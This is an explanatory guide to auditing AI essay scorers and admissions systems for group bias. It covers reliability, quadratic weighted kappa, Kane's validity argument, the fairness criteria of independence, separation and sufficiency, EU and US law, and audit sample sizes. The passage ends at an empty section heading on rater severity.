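# Auditing AI grading and admissions systems with psychometric fairness methods

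## AI in grading and admissions, and the basic terms of test fairness

Schools and testing companies use artificial intelligence to score essays and short written answers, and admissions offices can use it to evaluate applicants. Any such system raises the question of whether people from different groups who have the same ability get the same scores. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental qualities, have studied that question in tests for about sixty years. Their methods need only people's responses, their scores and some information about who they are, so an auditor can apply many of them to machine-generated scores.

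An AI scorer is any automated system that assigns a score to a response. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a training course for test specialists, describes automated scoring as using computer algorithms to imitate human scoring, and attributes its spread to speed and lower cost. Algorithms can imitate human scoring in two main ways, which raise different concerns for an auditor.

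### Regression on text features

Automated essay scoring goes back to Ellis Page, who began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page coined the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality a reader cares about, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can measure in its place, such as the share of uncommon words. In the first trial, which Page described in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punch cards, and a program extracted 30 proxes from each, including its length, number of commas and average word length. Multiple regression was then used to weight the proxes so that their sum came as close as possible to the teachers' judgments. The correlation between the two was .71, so the proxes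 accounted for about half of the variation in the human scores.

Page also derived weights from 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. The paper reports the correlations among five "judges" of the second set (four teachers and the computer), and in the heading Page invites readers to guess which judge is the computer. No judge stands out in the correlations, which range from .44 to .61.

Average word length and the variation in word length correlated most strongly with the teachers' judgments (.51 and .53), though few teachers would give credit for long words as such. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. Two essays of equal merit could therefore get different scores because one writer preferred short words. If that preference is more common in one group of students than in another, the program will treat the groups differently even if it has no information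 about who belongs to them.

E-rater, the essay scorer of the testing organization ETS, has the same structure and better features, as Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey describe in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). The version ETS researchers published in 2006 uses ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, two concern organization and development, two concern vocabulary, and two measure how closely the essay resembles other essays at each score level. A linear regression of human ratings on these features produces the score. Later systems use more flexible machine-learning methods and far more features, including indicators for particular runs of characters or words. The features often outnumber the essays in the sample, which makes them too numerous for anyone to judge one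 by one.

### Large language models as scorers

A large language model (LLM) can score a response without a list of features. In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives the model the student's response and a rubric, which describes what each score level requires, and asks for a score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses this arrangement and treats each model as another rater. The researchers used fixed prompts, set the model to give its most probable output, and compared each score with a consensus of human scores. Other designs score in steps. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes AutoScore, which first extracts the parts of a response that are relevant to the rubric and then assigns a score.

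The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the model's training on essays that people have already scored. Like Page's regression, a fine-tuned LLM learns from human scores, so it can pick up the raters' prejudices along with their standards. A prompted LLM gets at most a few scored essays from the developer. How it grades depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, and may change when the provider updates the model. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a study in which the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from one occasion to the next.

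### Where AI scores enter education

By 2023, according to Johnson and McCaffrey, automated systems were scoring tens of millions of responses a year from American elementary and secondary students, and some states had switched to automated scoring for all student responses. Automated scoring was also used in PISA and PIAAC, the international surveys that compare the skills of students and adults across countries, and in high-stakes tests such as the GRE, the GMAT, the TOEFL and the Duolingo English Test.

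The last four are tests that universities ask applicants to take, so an admissions office may rely on AI scores even if it has never bought an AI product. The office can also use AI itself to score application essays against a rubric, rate personal qualities such as leadership or persistence from essays and recommendation letters, or rank whole files. Essay scoring raises much the same problems as grading, but a ranking of files is harder to check because there is usually no rubric. A ranking system trained on past admission decisions will reproduce the office's old preferences, while one trained on the later grades of admitted students will depend on how their professors graded.

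### True scores, reliability and agreement

The construct is the ability or quality that a score is meant to measure, such as skill in argumentative writing. A test can unintentionally measure something other than its construct. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the example of a math test with so much text that it ends up measuring reading.

Human scores are the usual standard for judging an AI scorer, and human raters disagree. Psychometricians deal with this by splitting each human score H into two parts:

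H = T + error

T is the true score, the average score a response would get from all the raters who might have scored it. If an essay's true score is 4.2, a rater who gives it a 4 makes an error of −0.2, and a rater who gives it a 5 makes an error of +0.8.

The true score T can be biased despite its name, because it is an average of opinions about one response. If nearly all raters mark down a certain dialect, students who write in it will have low true scores, and averaging more ratings will not reveal the problem. Johnson and McCaffrey assume in their fairness tests that the human ratings are fair, and they insist that an auditor check the raters first. A true score also applies to only one essay, and a good writer who knows nothing about the topic may write a poor one. They therefore distinguish T from the student's overall writing ability, which they define as the average of the student's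 true scores over all the comparable tasks that the test might have set.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of error)

If true scores have a variance of 0.6 and errors a variance of 0.4, the reliability is .60. The correlation between two independent ratings of the same essays estimates reliability if the raters are interchangeable. By that measure, a single teacher's grade in Page's study had a reliability of about one half.

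Low reliability in human ratings makes any scorer judged against them look worse than it is, since even a perfect scorer could not predict the raters' errors. Page had groups of eight teachers rate essays on five traits, and their pooled ratings were less reliable for creativity (.72) than for mechanics (.85). The computer's correlation with the creativity ratings was .66 after an adjustment for the number of predictors. Dividing by the square root of .72 corrects for the teachers' inconsistency and raises the figure to .78. The corrected figure for mechanics was lower, at .69. Much of the computer's apparent difficulty with creativity, the trait on which critics most expected it to fail, came from the unreliability of the human ratings.

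For agreement between two sets of scores, researchers mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of LLMs that score children's short answers, works from 890 separate QWK values. The statistic compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect from chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap under random pairing of the same scores)

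Because the gaps are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. If the average squared gap between AI and human scores is 0.5 and random pairing would give 2.0, then QWK is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives the usual benchmarks, which are above .70 for acceptable agreement and above .80 for strong agreement. PARCC, a testing consortium of American states, required only .40, as long as the AI scorer's agreement with a human came within .10 of the agreement between two humans. Early LLMs varied widely. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* collects results that include .388 for GPT-3 on 12,100 TOEFL essays from a prompt alone, and .78 for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned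 on TOEFL essays. Those models are years old, so their results are poor evidence of what a current model can do with a prompt.

A high QWK does not rule out bias. An audit compares a focal group, whose treatment is in question, with a reference group. For example, it might compare students who learned English as a second language with students who grew up speaking it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 essays come from the focal group, and that the AI scorer gives each of those 50 one point less than the human raters do but matches them exactly on the other 950. The average squared gap is then 0.05. If pairing the scores at random would again give an average squared gap of about 2.0, QWK is above .97, which indicates nearly perfect agreement despite the lower scores for the whole focal group.

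### Group differences and bias

A group difference is a gap between the average scores of two groups. Bias is a systematic difference between the scores of people from different groups who are equal on the construct. Public arguments about testing often confuse the two.

A hypothetical state writing exam uses a six-point scale. Students from low-income families average 3.3 and other students average 3.9. The essay question asks whether a ski resort should be allowed to expand.

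The gap may come from schooling. If the low-income students have had less experienced teachers and fewer writing assignments, they may on average write weaker arguments, and accurate scores will reflect that. The gap is then a real and perhaps unjust difference in skill, and changing the scorer would not remove it. The gap may also come from the task. Students who have never been near a ski resort may have little to say about one, although they could argue well about a bus route. Human raters and the AI scorer will then agree on low scores for their thin essays, and both will underestimate the students' ability. Finally, the gap may come from the scorer. Human raters might find the essays of equally able students equally good while the AI scorer takes off points for short words or unusual phrasing.

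Schooling, the task and the scorer can all contribute to the same gap. Schooling might account for 0.4 of the 0.6 points, and the task and the scorer for 0.1 each. Comparing AI scores with human scores would then detect only the 0.1 due to the scorer.

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for test specialists, addressed this confusion in 2019, after a letter urged the University of California to stop using admissions tests. The letter treated score gaps between racial groups, and between richer and poorer students, as proof of bias. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) compares that reasoning to "blaming a thermometer for global warming" and points to unequal schools, teachers and course offerings. NCME is right that a gap alone does not prove bias, but its statement also attributes the gaps on admissions tests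 to unequal opportunity. Listing plausible causes does not establish that claim; the tests themselves must also be checked for bias. Under the professional standards that NCME cites, a group difference should prompt closer scrutiny for possible bias.

### How ideas of test fairness changed

Test developers first looked for bias in predictions. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, connect this work with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which brought entrance and hiring tests under public scrutiny. T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at ETS, proposed that a test is biased for a group if a regression line fitted to everyone consistently overpredicts or underpredicts that group's later performance. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students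 than they earned, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the grades may have been more biased than the test. In the 1970s other researchers proposed rival criteria, several of them close or identical to what machine-learning researchers now call independence, separation and sufficiency. They also showed that the criteria generally conflict. The field never agreed on which to prefer, and this research largely stopped after 1976.

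Researchers turned their attention to single questions, or items. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called an item unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. Violations of this condition became known as differential item functioning, and checking for them became a standard part of test development during the 1980s. These checks were practical because developers could use the total test score as the measure of ability and did not have to wait years for college grades.

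The current view treats fairness as part of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of a score. The main source for this view is the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education publishes jointly with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association. The Buros Center for Testing, in *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, calls the fairness chapter, which merged three earlier ones, the most extensive change from the previous edition. The chapter defines fairness as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing context" so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. The Center for Assessment summarizes a fair test as one that measures the same construct in everyone, produces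 scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and neither helps nor hinders people because of characteristics unrelated to the construct.

This definition covers cases that the older ones can miss. A student with a disability might dictate an essay to speech-recognition software that leaves out most of the commas. If an AI scorer counts commas, the student loses points for something unrelated to the quality of the argument, and there may be too few such students for the effect to show up in any group statistic.

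NCME's *Testing Standards* lists the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them among the issues behind the 2014 revision of the *Standards*, with automated essay scoring as an example. An auditor who cannot inspect the algorithm can still learn a good deal from its scores if the vendor or the school releases them with the responses and the students' group membership.

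## Deciding what the audit must show

The auditor begins by writing down what the school or vendor claims about its scores, in a form that evidence could contradict. For example, the claim might be that essays with the same true score get the same AI score on average, whether or not their writers grew up speaking English. This claim specifies the groups, the scores and the comparison, while "the scorer is fair" is too vague to test. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter, because it is easy to justify calling a gap small after seeing the results.

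A written list also makes it harder to pass off evidence for one claim as evidence for another. LanguageCert, an English-testing company, checked whether its automated writing scorer stayed within an acceptable range of trained human markers under operational conditions. The company says this phase of validation concerned large-scale score behavior, not effects on subgroups. The results therefore give a university some evidence about the scorer's overall performance but none about bias.

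### Kane's validity argument

Test specialists often organize their claims with a method that the validity theorist Michael Kane introduced in 1992 and restated in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The developer first sets out an interpretation/use argument, the chain of claims leading from a test taker's performance to a decision. The next step, the validity argument, is to weigh the evidence for and against each claim.

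*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, defines the four links in the chain. Scoring turns an observed performance into a score. Generalization treats that score as a reflection of how the person performs in the test setting, beyond the particular tasks that came up. Extrapolation treats it as a reflection of real-world performance. The decision link ("implications" in the guide) uses the score to justify an action.

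Suppose that a university gives each applicant 40 minutes to write an essay on an unseen question. An AI scorer grades the essays from 1 to 6, and the university rejects anyone who scores below 4. The focal group is applicants who learned English as a second language. Some notation from Johnson and McCaffrey helps to keep the links apart. M is the AI score, T is the essay's true score, and θ (theta) is the applicant's overall writing ability. T and θ are related as follows:

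T = θ + δ

Here δ (delta) is how much better or worse this essay is than the applicant's usual work on comparable questions. The scoring claim is that M reflects T, the generalization claim is that T reflects θ, and the extrapolation claim is that θ reflects how the applicant will write in university courses.

An AI scorer trained mainly on essays by native speakers may learn to reward idioms that second-language writers seldom use. It will then score their essays lower than equally good essays by other people. An auditor can detect this by comparing AI and human scores within each group, if the comparison allows for error in the human scores. In a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's collection, Suzanne Lane describes a test of spoken English in which the AI scorer gave German speakers lower scores than human raters did, relative to other language groups. The researchers suspected that the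 scorer lacked features relevant to German speakers.

Agreement with human raters does not prove the scoring claim, because the AI scorer may reproduce the raters' mistakes. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites research in which a typical rater undervalued answers in nonstandard English that were functionally equivalent to answers in standard English. The scorer may also fail to measure part of the construct, a fault psychometricians call construct underrepresentation. ETS researchers whom Aull quotes acknowledged in 2013 that the automated systems of the time did not explicitly evaluate the validity of reasoning or the strength of evidence. That omission most hurts writers whose arguments are better than their prose, and second-language writers may often be among them. An LLM with a rubric may assess arguments better, but the auditor should test this, for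 example by replacing an essay's evidence with irrelevant facts and checking whether the score falls.

Generalization can fail when the questions suit one group's experience, as the earlier question about a ski resort does. For the other group, δ is then below zero on average. δ may also average zero in the focal group but vary more than it does in the reference group. A single essay then gives the university less information about each second-language applicant, even though the group's average is correct. To detect either problem, the auditor needs several essays on different questions from a sample of each group. If every question in the pool has the same slant, however, comparing questions will not reveal it, and people who know the group will have to read the questions. The scorer can also weaken generalization. Lane notes that an algorithm built for one question may predict human scores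 on that question more accurately than a general algorithm but generalize less well.

Extrapolation can fail because a timed essay differs from coursework. Some second-language writers need longer to draft but do well when they have a week and a dictionary. The score may then measure their timed writing accurately and still underestimate how they will write at university. Auditors would check this against the writing grades of admitted students. If second-language students who scored 4 earn better grades than native speakers who scored 4, the score underpredicts for the second-language students. The university will have no such grades for the applicants it rejected.

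A different group may lose out at the decision link. Suppose applicants can retake the essay for a fee and the university counts only their best score. Every scorer makes some random errors, so people who can afford five attempts will probably get at least one score that is higher than their essay deserves. Poorer applicants are then at a disadvantage even if no single score is biased. To check for this, the auditor would take richer and poorer applicants who had the same first score and compare their number of attempts and their admission rates.

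Kane treats the interpretation of a score and its use as separate things to validate. Good evidence that a score measures writing does not show that a university should reject applicants who fall below a cutoff. Negative consequences can make a use unacceptable without discrediting the interpretation, though specialists dispute whether consequences belong under validity. The university might have to drop its cutoff but could still use the scores to advise new students.

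Lane and Scott Marion add a link before scoring, the performance inference, which is the claim that the task brings out the intended skill. An applicant who has rarely used a keyboard may produce a short, awkward essay from which no scorer could correctly judge their writing ability. Asking applicants to think aloud as they work can show whether they are struggling with the argument or with the equipment.

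Kane's method does not determine which claims an argument must include, so a vendor could include only claims it already knows it can support. Lane therefore recommends that members of the affected groups help specify the argument, and the practical guide advises collecting evidence on the most questionable assumptions first. Specialists also disagree about where evidence belongs, though the label matters little as long as somebody tests the claim. For example, Lane discusses the scores of the German speakers under generalization, but by the definitions above, a gap between AI and human scores on the same responses concerns scoring.

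### The framework of Williamson, Xi and Breyer

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS turned this general method into a procedure for AI scorers in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Their guidelines are for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human ones. The researchers ask for five kinds of evidence: the fit between the scorer's capabilities and the test's purpose, agreement with human scores, associations with independent measures, generalizability across tasks and test forms, and consequences for the whole population and for subgroups.

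They also suggest four fairness checks, which Johnson and McCaffrey summarize. The table sets the evidence and the checks beside Kane's links.

| Link | Evidence for the scorer as a whole | Fairness check by group |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Fit to the test's purpose; agreement with human scores | Standardized mean difference between AI and human scores; association between AI and human scores |
| Generalization | Generalizability across tasks and test forms | Reliability of test scores |
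| Extrapolation | Associations with independent measures | Prediction of an external criterion, such as later grades |
| Decision | Consequences for the population and subgroups | None of the four |

Testing programs have used much less than the whole framework. Of the four fairness checks, only the standardized mean difference has a numerical limit, 0.10, and in Johnson and McCaffrey's experience evaluators use it most. It was the only fairness check required in a competition to build AI scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal survey of what American students know. Johnson and McCaffrey consider it the only direct test of bias among the four. But it tests only the scoring, so the essay question or the cutoff may still put a group at a disadvantage even when a scorer passes.

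Williamson and colleagues intended their guidelines to carry over to new scoring systems. LLMs need an additional check, because a model may give the same essay different scores on different occasions. An auditor can have the model score each essay several times and test whether the scores are less stable for one group's essays than for another's.

### Three criteria of fairness

The claim about essays with the same true score is one of several definitions of equal treatment, and a scorer can meet one definition and fail another. Johnson and McCaffrey take three of these definitions from the machine-learning literature. In the formulas, G is the group, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of," and a vertical bar means "among people with the same."

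- Independence, M ⊥ G: AI scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, M ⊥ G | T: among essays with the same true score, AI scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, T ⊥ G | M: among essays with the same AI score, true scores have the same distribution in every group.

An invented example with two outcomes shows the difference. An essay is adequate if its true score is at least 4, and it passes if its AI score is at least 4. The AI scorer passes 90 percent of adequate essays and 10 percent of inadequate ones in both groups.

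| | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 100 | 100 |
| Adequate essays | 60 | 30 |
| Passing essays | 58 | 34 |
| Essays both adequate and passing | 54 | 27 |
| Share of adequate essays that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Share of passing essays that are adequate | 93% | 79% |

Separation holds, because essays of the same standard have the same chance of passing in both groups. Independence fails, because 58 percent of one group passes and 34 percent of the other. Sufficiency also fails, because a pass is weaker evidence of adequacy in the focal group. The scorer makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, but the focal group has more inadequate essays, so more of its passes are mistaken. In general, a scorer that makes errors cannot satisfy all three criteria when the groups differ in true standing.

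Separation matters most to an applicant, who wants the same score that anyone else would get for the same work. An admissions officer, who sees only the score, needs sufficiency, so that a given score means the same thing for every applicant. Johnson and McCaffrey consider both criteria reasonable for educational tests, but the new statistical methods they propose test for separation.

The auditor must also say whether a claim concerns the essay or the writer. Johnson and McCaffrey describe a scorer whose features capture only part of what human raters judge. If the part it misses is related to overall writing ability (θ), and groups differ in ability, then that part is also related to group membership, and the scorer violates both separation and sufficiency for single essays. It can still be fair as a measure of the writer if people with the same θ get the same average score regardless of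 group.

### The dispute over independence

Psychometricians usually reject independence as a standard for scores. Johnson and McCaffrey call it too strict, because forcing equal averages is unfair to a group that really writes better. In the earlier example of the state writing exam, students from low-income families scored 0.6 points below the others, and weaker schooling accounted for 0.4 of those points. Equalizing the averages would require adding all 0.6 points to the low-income students' scores, and the results would no longer show that their schools were failing them. Independence can also conceal bias. If a focal group writes 0.3 points better than the reference group and a biased scorer takes 0.3 points off the focal group's scores, the averages match.

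A lawsuit led to an early attempt to apply a similar idea. The Golden Rule Insurance Company had alleged that ETS's licensing exam for insurance agents discriminated against Black candidates. In a 1984 settlement, ETS agreed to favor, among questions on the same subject, those with smaller gaps between the success rates of Black and white candidates. Measurement specialists objected that a gap on a question may reflect real differences in knowledge, and ETS's president later called the settlement a mistake.

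The case for independence is stronger in selection. Admission is an opportunity, and applicants who attended bad schools may reasonably object to losing it because of their schooling. Johnson and McCaffrey quote the assessment researchers Caroline Gipps and Gordon Stobart, who argue that a standardized test's claim to fairness is in question unless equal educational opportunity came first. Independence is also more practical to check, because separation and sufficiency both require a trustworthy measure of true standing. If professors grade a group too harshly, a system that predicts those grades perfectly will satisfy both criteria and pass on the professors' bias. Independence requires only the decisions and the applicants' group membership, so an auditor can check it for everyone who applied, including those the university rejected.

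Independence, meaning equal admission rates across groups, is a poor goal on its own, since a university could achieve it by admitting people at random, or by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. It is more useful as a prompt to investigate. Unequal rates give the auditor a reason to test each link in the argument, though equal rates don't justify skipping those tests.

### Professional standards

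The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for both documentation and group-level evidence. Under Standard 4.19, developers of automated scoring for complex responses should document the characteristics of responses at each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. A vendor could do this without comparing any groups. Under Standard 3.8, which applies to both human and machine scoring, developers or users of tests with written or other constructed responses should collect and report evidence that score interpretations are valid for relevant subgroups. The *Standards* are professional guidance, not law, and they set no maximum gap between groups.

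The *Standards* are being revised, and AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The program for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April 10 session on the foundations chapters, one of three at which the sponsors updated their members and invited comments. Until a new edition appears, auditors should use the 2014 text, which NCME and its partners have offered for free since 2021.

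The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, an industry body, issued joint guidelines on technology-based assessment in 2022, which are also voluntary. Johnson and McCaffrey list them and ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) among the sources that recommend going beyond statistical tests of bias. A broader review also covers how developers built and tuned the model, whose responses they used, what the features measure, how the human raters worked, and what happens to test takers as a result. Much of this evidence comes from documents and supplements the group comparisons.

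### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most explicit legal demand for group-level evidence. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, or assess what level of education a person should receive. Essay scorers and admissions rankings can both count as high-risk. Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile individuals.

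The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. Public institutions must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The Act does not specify whether to use independence, separation or sufficiency, and it sets no limit on the size of a gap between groups. For educational systems, providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

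The Act originally applied these obligations from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, including education. A vendor's current duties depend on the outcome of that proposal, so an audit plan should take the date from the consolidated text in force at the time of the audit.

### US law

American federal law has no comparable requirement to test AI scorers by group. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most universities. The statute itself covers intentional discrimination, and regulations under it have also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification.

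A disparate-impact case proceeds in three stages. The complainant shows that a practice causes unequal outcomes, the institution shows that the practice serves an educational need, and the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. A test of independence therefore flags unequal outcomes, and the institution uses the validity argument to defend the practice. The four-fifths rule for judging whether outcomes are unequal comes from federal guidelines on employment, not education.

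Disparate-impact cases under Title VI have become hard to bring. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. An executive order in April 2025 made that enforcement a low priority for the agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. Some states, including California and Illinois, have their own disparate-impact rules for public programs. Audit evidence may also matter in a case about intentional discrimination. Keeping a scorer despite a known gap does not by itself prove that a school intended to discriminate, but a court may consider the gap along with other evidence.

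*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) limits what a university can do about a racial gap. The Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Using an AI system that counts race in an applicant's favor, or setting a different cutoff for each racial group, would conflict with that ruling, so a university cannot safely achieve independence by adjusting scores according to race. The ruling concerned the use of race in choosing students and did not forbid universities to analyze their results by race.

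The Court did allow universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they give credit only for qualities the applicant has shown, such as courage or determination. That distinction is hard to enforce when an LLM scores the essays. An auditor can test whether the LLM follows it by changing only the race mentioned in an essay and checking whether the score changes.

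Disability law can protect a student without group statistics. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require private organizations that offer admissions tests to select and administer them so that the results reflect an applicant's aptitude or achievement rather than an impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. An applicant who lost points because dictation software left out commas could rely on that rule.

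## Assembling the audit sample and checking the human ratings

An audit needs a set of responses, each with an AI score, at least one human score and the writer's group. Schools and vendors often have most of this information already, but they collected it for other reasons, and gaps in it limit what an auditor can find.

### Responses and double ratings

The audit sample must contain only responses that the developer did not use to build the scorer. A scorer fitted to one set of essays also fits chance patterns in that set, so it agrees with the raters more closely there than it will on new essays. Similarly, Johnson and McCaffrey point out that correcting a scorer to remove a group gap in the training sample does not guarantee fairness for other test takers.

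When essays are scarce, the developer can divide them into ten parts, train on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until every essay has a score from a version of the scorer that wasn't trained on it. For a prompted LLM, essays the developer used to refine the prompt count as training essays. Published essay collections are also risky, because the LLM's original training data may have included both the essays and their scores.

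The audit responses should be a random sample of everything the AI scores. Nesbitt and Quesen note in *Machines Imitating Humans*, an article from the research organization WestEd, that most programs send an essay to a person when the scoring engine's confidence is low. Those essays already have human scores, but they are the hard cases, so they may misrepresent how the AI treats a group in general.

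Two raters need to score some of the responses independently. With one rating per response, an auditor can see how much the scores vary but not how much of the variation is error. Two ratings of the same response share a true score, so any difference between them is error. Half the variance of those differences estimates the error variance of a single rating. If the ratings have a variance of 1.0 and the differences between paired ratings have a variance of 0.8, the error variance is 0.4 and the reliability is .60.

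In a reading test that Johnson and McCaffrey analyzed, a second person scored about 5 percent of the responses. One question had about 16,200 responses, so about 810 had two ratings. A group that made up 1 percent of the students would have contributed about eight of those, too few to show whether the raters were as reliable for that group as for others. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education avoids this problem on its state test by having two people score every high school English essay. Elsewhere, an auditor can commission extra second ratings for small groups. The second rater must not see the first score. The auditor should also leave out third ratings added to settle disagreements, because only essays with unusually large disagreements have them.

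### Group labels

A school may have records of race, sex, disability and English-learner status, while an admissions office may know only what applicants chose to disclose. People who leave a question blank may differ from those who answer it. The auditor can treat nonrespondents as a separate group and check whether AI scores differ from human scores in the same way for them as for everyone else. If they don't, the results for a group may not hold for members who didn't disclose that they belong to it.

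An auditor can guess missing labels from names or addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the AI scorer gives focal-group essays 0.30 points less than equally good essays by other people. If 80 percent of the people labeled as focal group belong to it, and so do 5 percent of those labeled as reference group, the measured gap will be 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.23 points. This calculation assumes that labeling mistakes are unrelated to how much the scorer marks a person down. Guessing the group from the essay itself breaks that assumption, because the writers identified correctly will tend to be those with the most distinctive writing, whom the scorer may mark down most.

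Broad categories can hide bias even when every test taker is labeled correctly. Johnson and McCaffrey cite a 2012 study in which Chinese test takers got relatively higher scores from an AI scorer than from human raters, while speakers of Arabic and Hindi got relatively lower ones. An audit by race would probably group the Chinese and Hindi-speaking test takers as Asian, and an audit by first language might combine all three groups as second-language writers. Either way, the opposite gaps would partly cancel out.

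Comparing average scores by race will also understate any penalty for using African American English, because many Black students do not write in it. Nesbitt and other WestEd researchers built an index of the dialect's features in student responses, which auditors can use to test whether writers who use those features get lower scores.

Intersections of groups need their own checks. A scorer might take 0.2 points off essays by second-language boys and add 0.2 to essays by second-language girls. If there are equal numbers of each, a check by language will show no gap, and a check by sex will show only a small one if most writers are native speakers. But intersections often contain few people. If 8 percent of 5,000 writers learned English as a second language, 15 percent have a disability, and the two are unrelated, only about 60 writers belong to both groups. The auditor should choose which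 combinations to check before seeing the scores, because checking all of them will produce some large gaps by chance.

### How many essays a group needs

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is a group's average AI score minus its average human score, divided by a standard deviation. Suppose that within a group both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate .75. The difference between an essay's AI score and its human score then has this variance:

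1 + 1 − (2 × 0.75) = 0.5

Its standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. With n essays, the 95 percent margin of error for the SMD is

margin = 1.96 × 0.71 / √n

Estimating the SMD to within 0.05 takes about 770 essays. With 100 essays the margin of error is 0.14, which is wider than the usual limit of 0.10 for the SMD. An estimate from 100 essays will fall outside that limit about 16 percent of the time when the true SMD is zero, and inside it about 24 percent of the time when the true SMD is 0.15. An audit of ten groups with 100 essays each would probably flag at least one group even if the scorer treated all ten alike.

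Higher agreement lowers the required number, to about 310 essays if the correlation is .90. Comparing two groups takes more data, since the margin for the difference between their SMDs is 0.07 with 770 essays in each group. These figures hold only if the essays are independent. If each rater scored 20 essays, and the gaps between AI and human scores correlate .05 among essays with the same rater, the auditor needs 770 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1,500 essays.

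A simple random sample would have to include 38,500 essays to get 770 from a group that makes up 2 percent of test takers. Nesbitt and Quesen therefore recommend oversampling, or taking a larger share of each small group's essays than of each large group's. The auditor must then weight the groups back to their true proportions when calculating any figure for all test takers.

### Borrowing information for small groups

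Some groups will never have 770 members. Empirical Bayesian methods make better use of small groups by combining each group's result with the results of the others. In a simple version,

estimate = w × (group's own SMD) + (1 − w) × (average SMD of all groups)

w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true SMDs across groups, and E is the sampling variance of this group's SMD. The auditor estimates V and the average from the audit data, which is why the method is called empirical.

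Suppose the average is zero and V is 0.0025, so true SMDs typically lie about 0.05 from the average. A group with 100 essays has an SMD of −0.21. Its sampling variance is 0.5/100, or 0.005, so w is one third and the estimate is −0.07. With 1,000 essays, w would be 0.83 and the estimate about −0.18.

The auditor can also use a loss function, which specifies how bad it is to miss a bias compared with raising a false alarm. If missing a bias is four times as bad, the auditor should flag any group with more than a 20 percent chance that its true SMD is beyond the limit of 0.10. In the example, that chance is about 23 percent for the group with 100 essays, so the auditor should flag it even though its estimated SMD of −0.07 is within the limit.

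Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000) tested a rule of this kind for detecting biased test questions, which performed better than the common three-category system, especially in small samples. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025), in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics*, applies the same combination of empirical Bayes and loss functions to AI scorers. It reports that the method is robust to small samples and outperforms traditional approaches.

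Borrowing information across groups makes sense only if the groups are broadly alike. Suppose a scorer grades nearly everyone fairly, but not students who dictate their essays. Combining their result with everyone else's will hide part of the bias. The auditor should therefore report the group's own SMD and its margin of error beside the combined estimate.

### Rater severity and differential rater functioning

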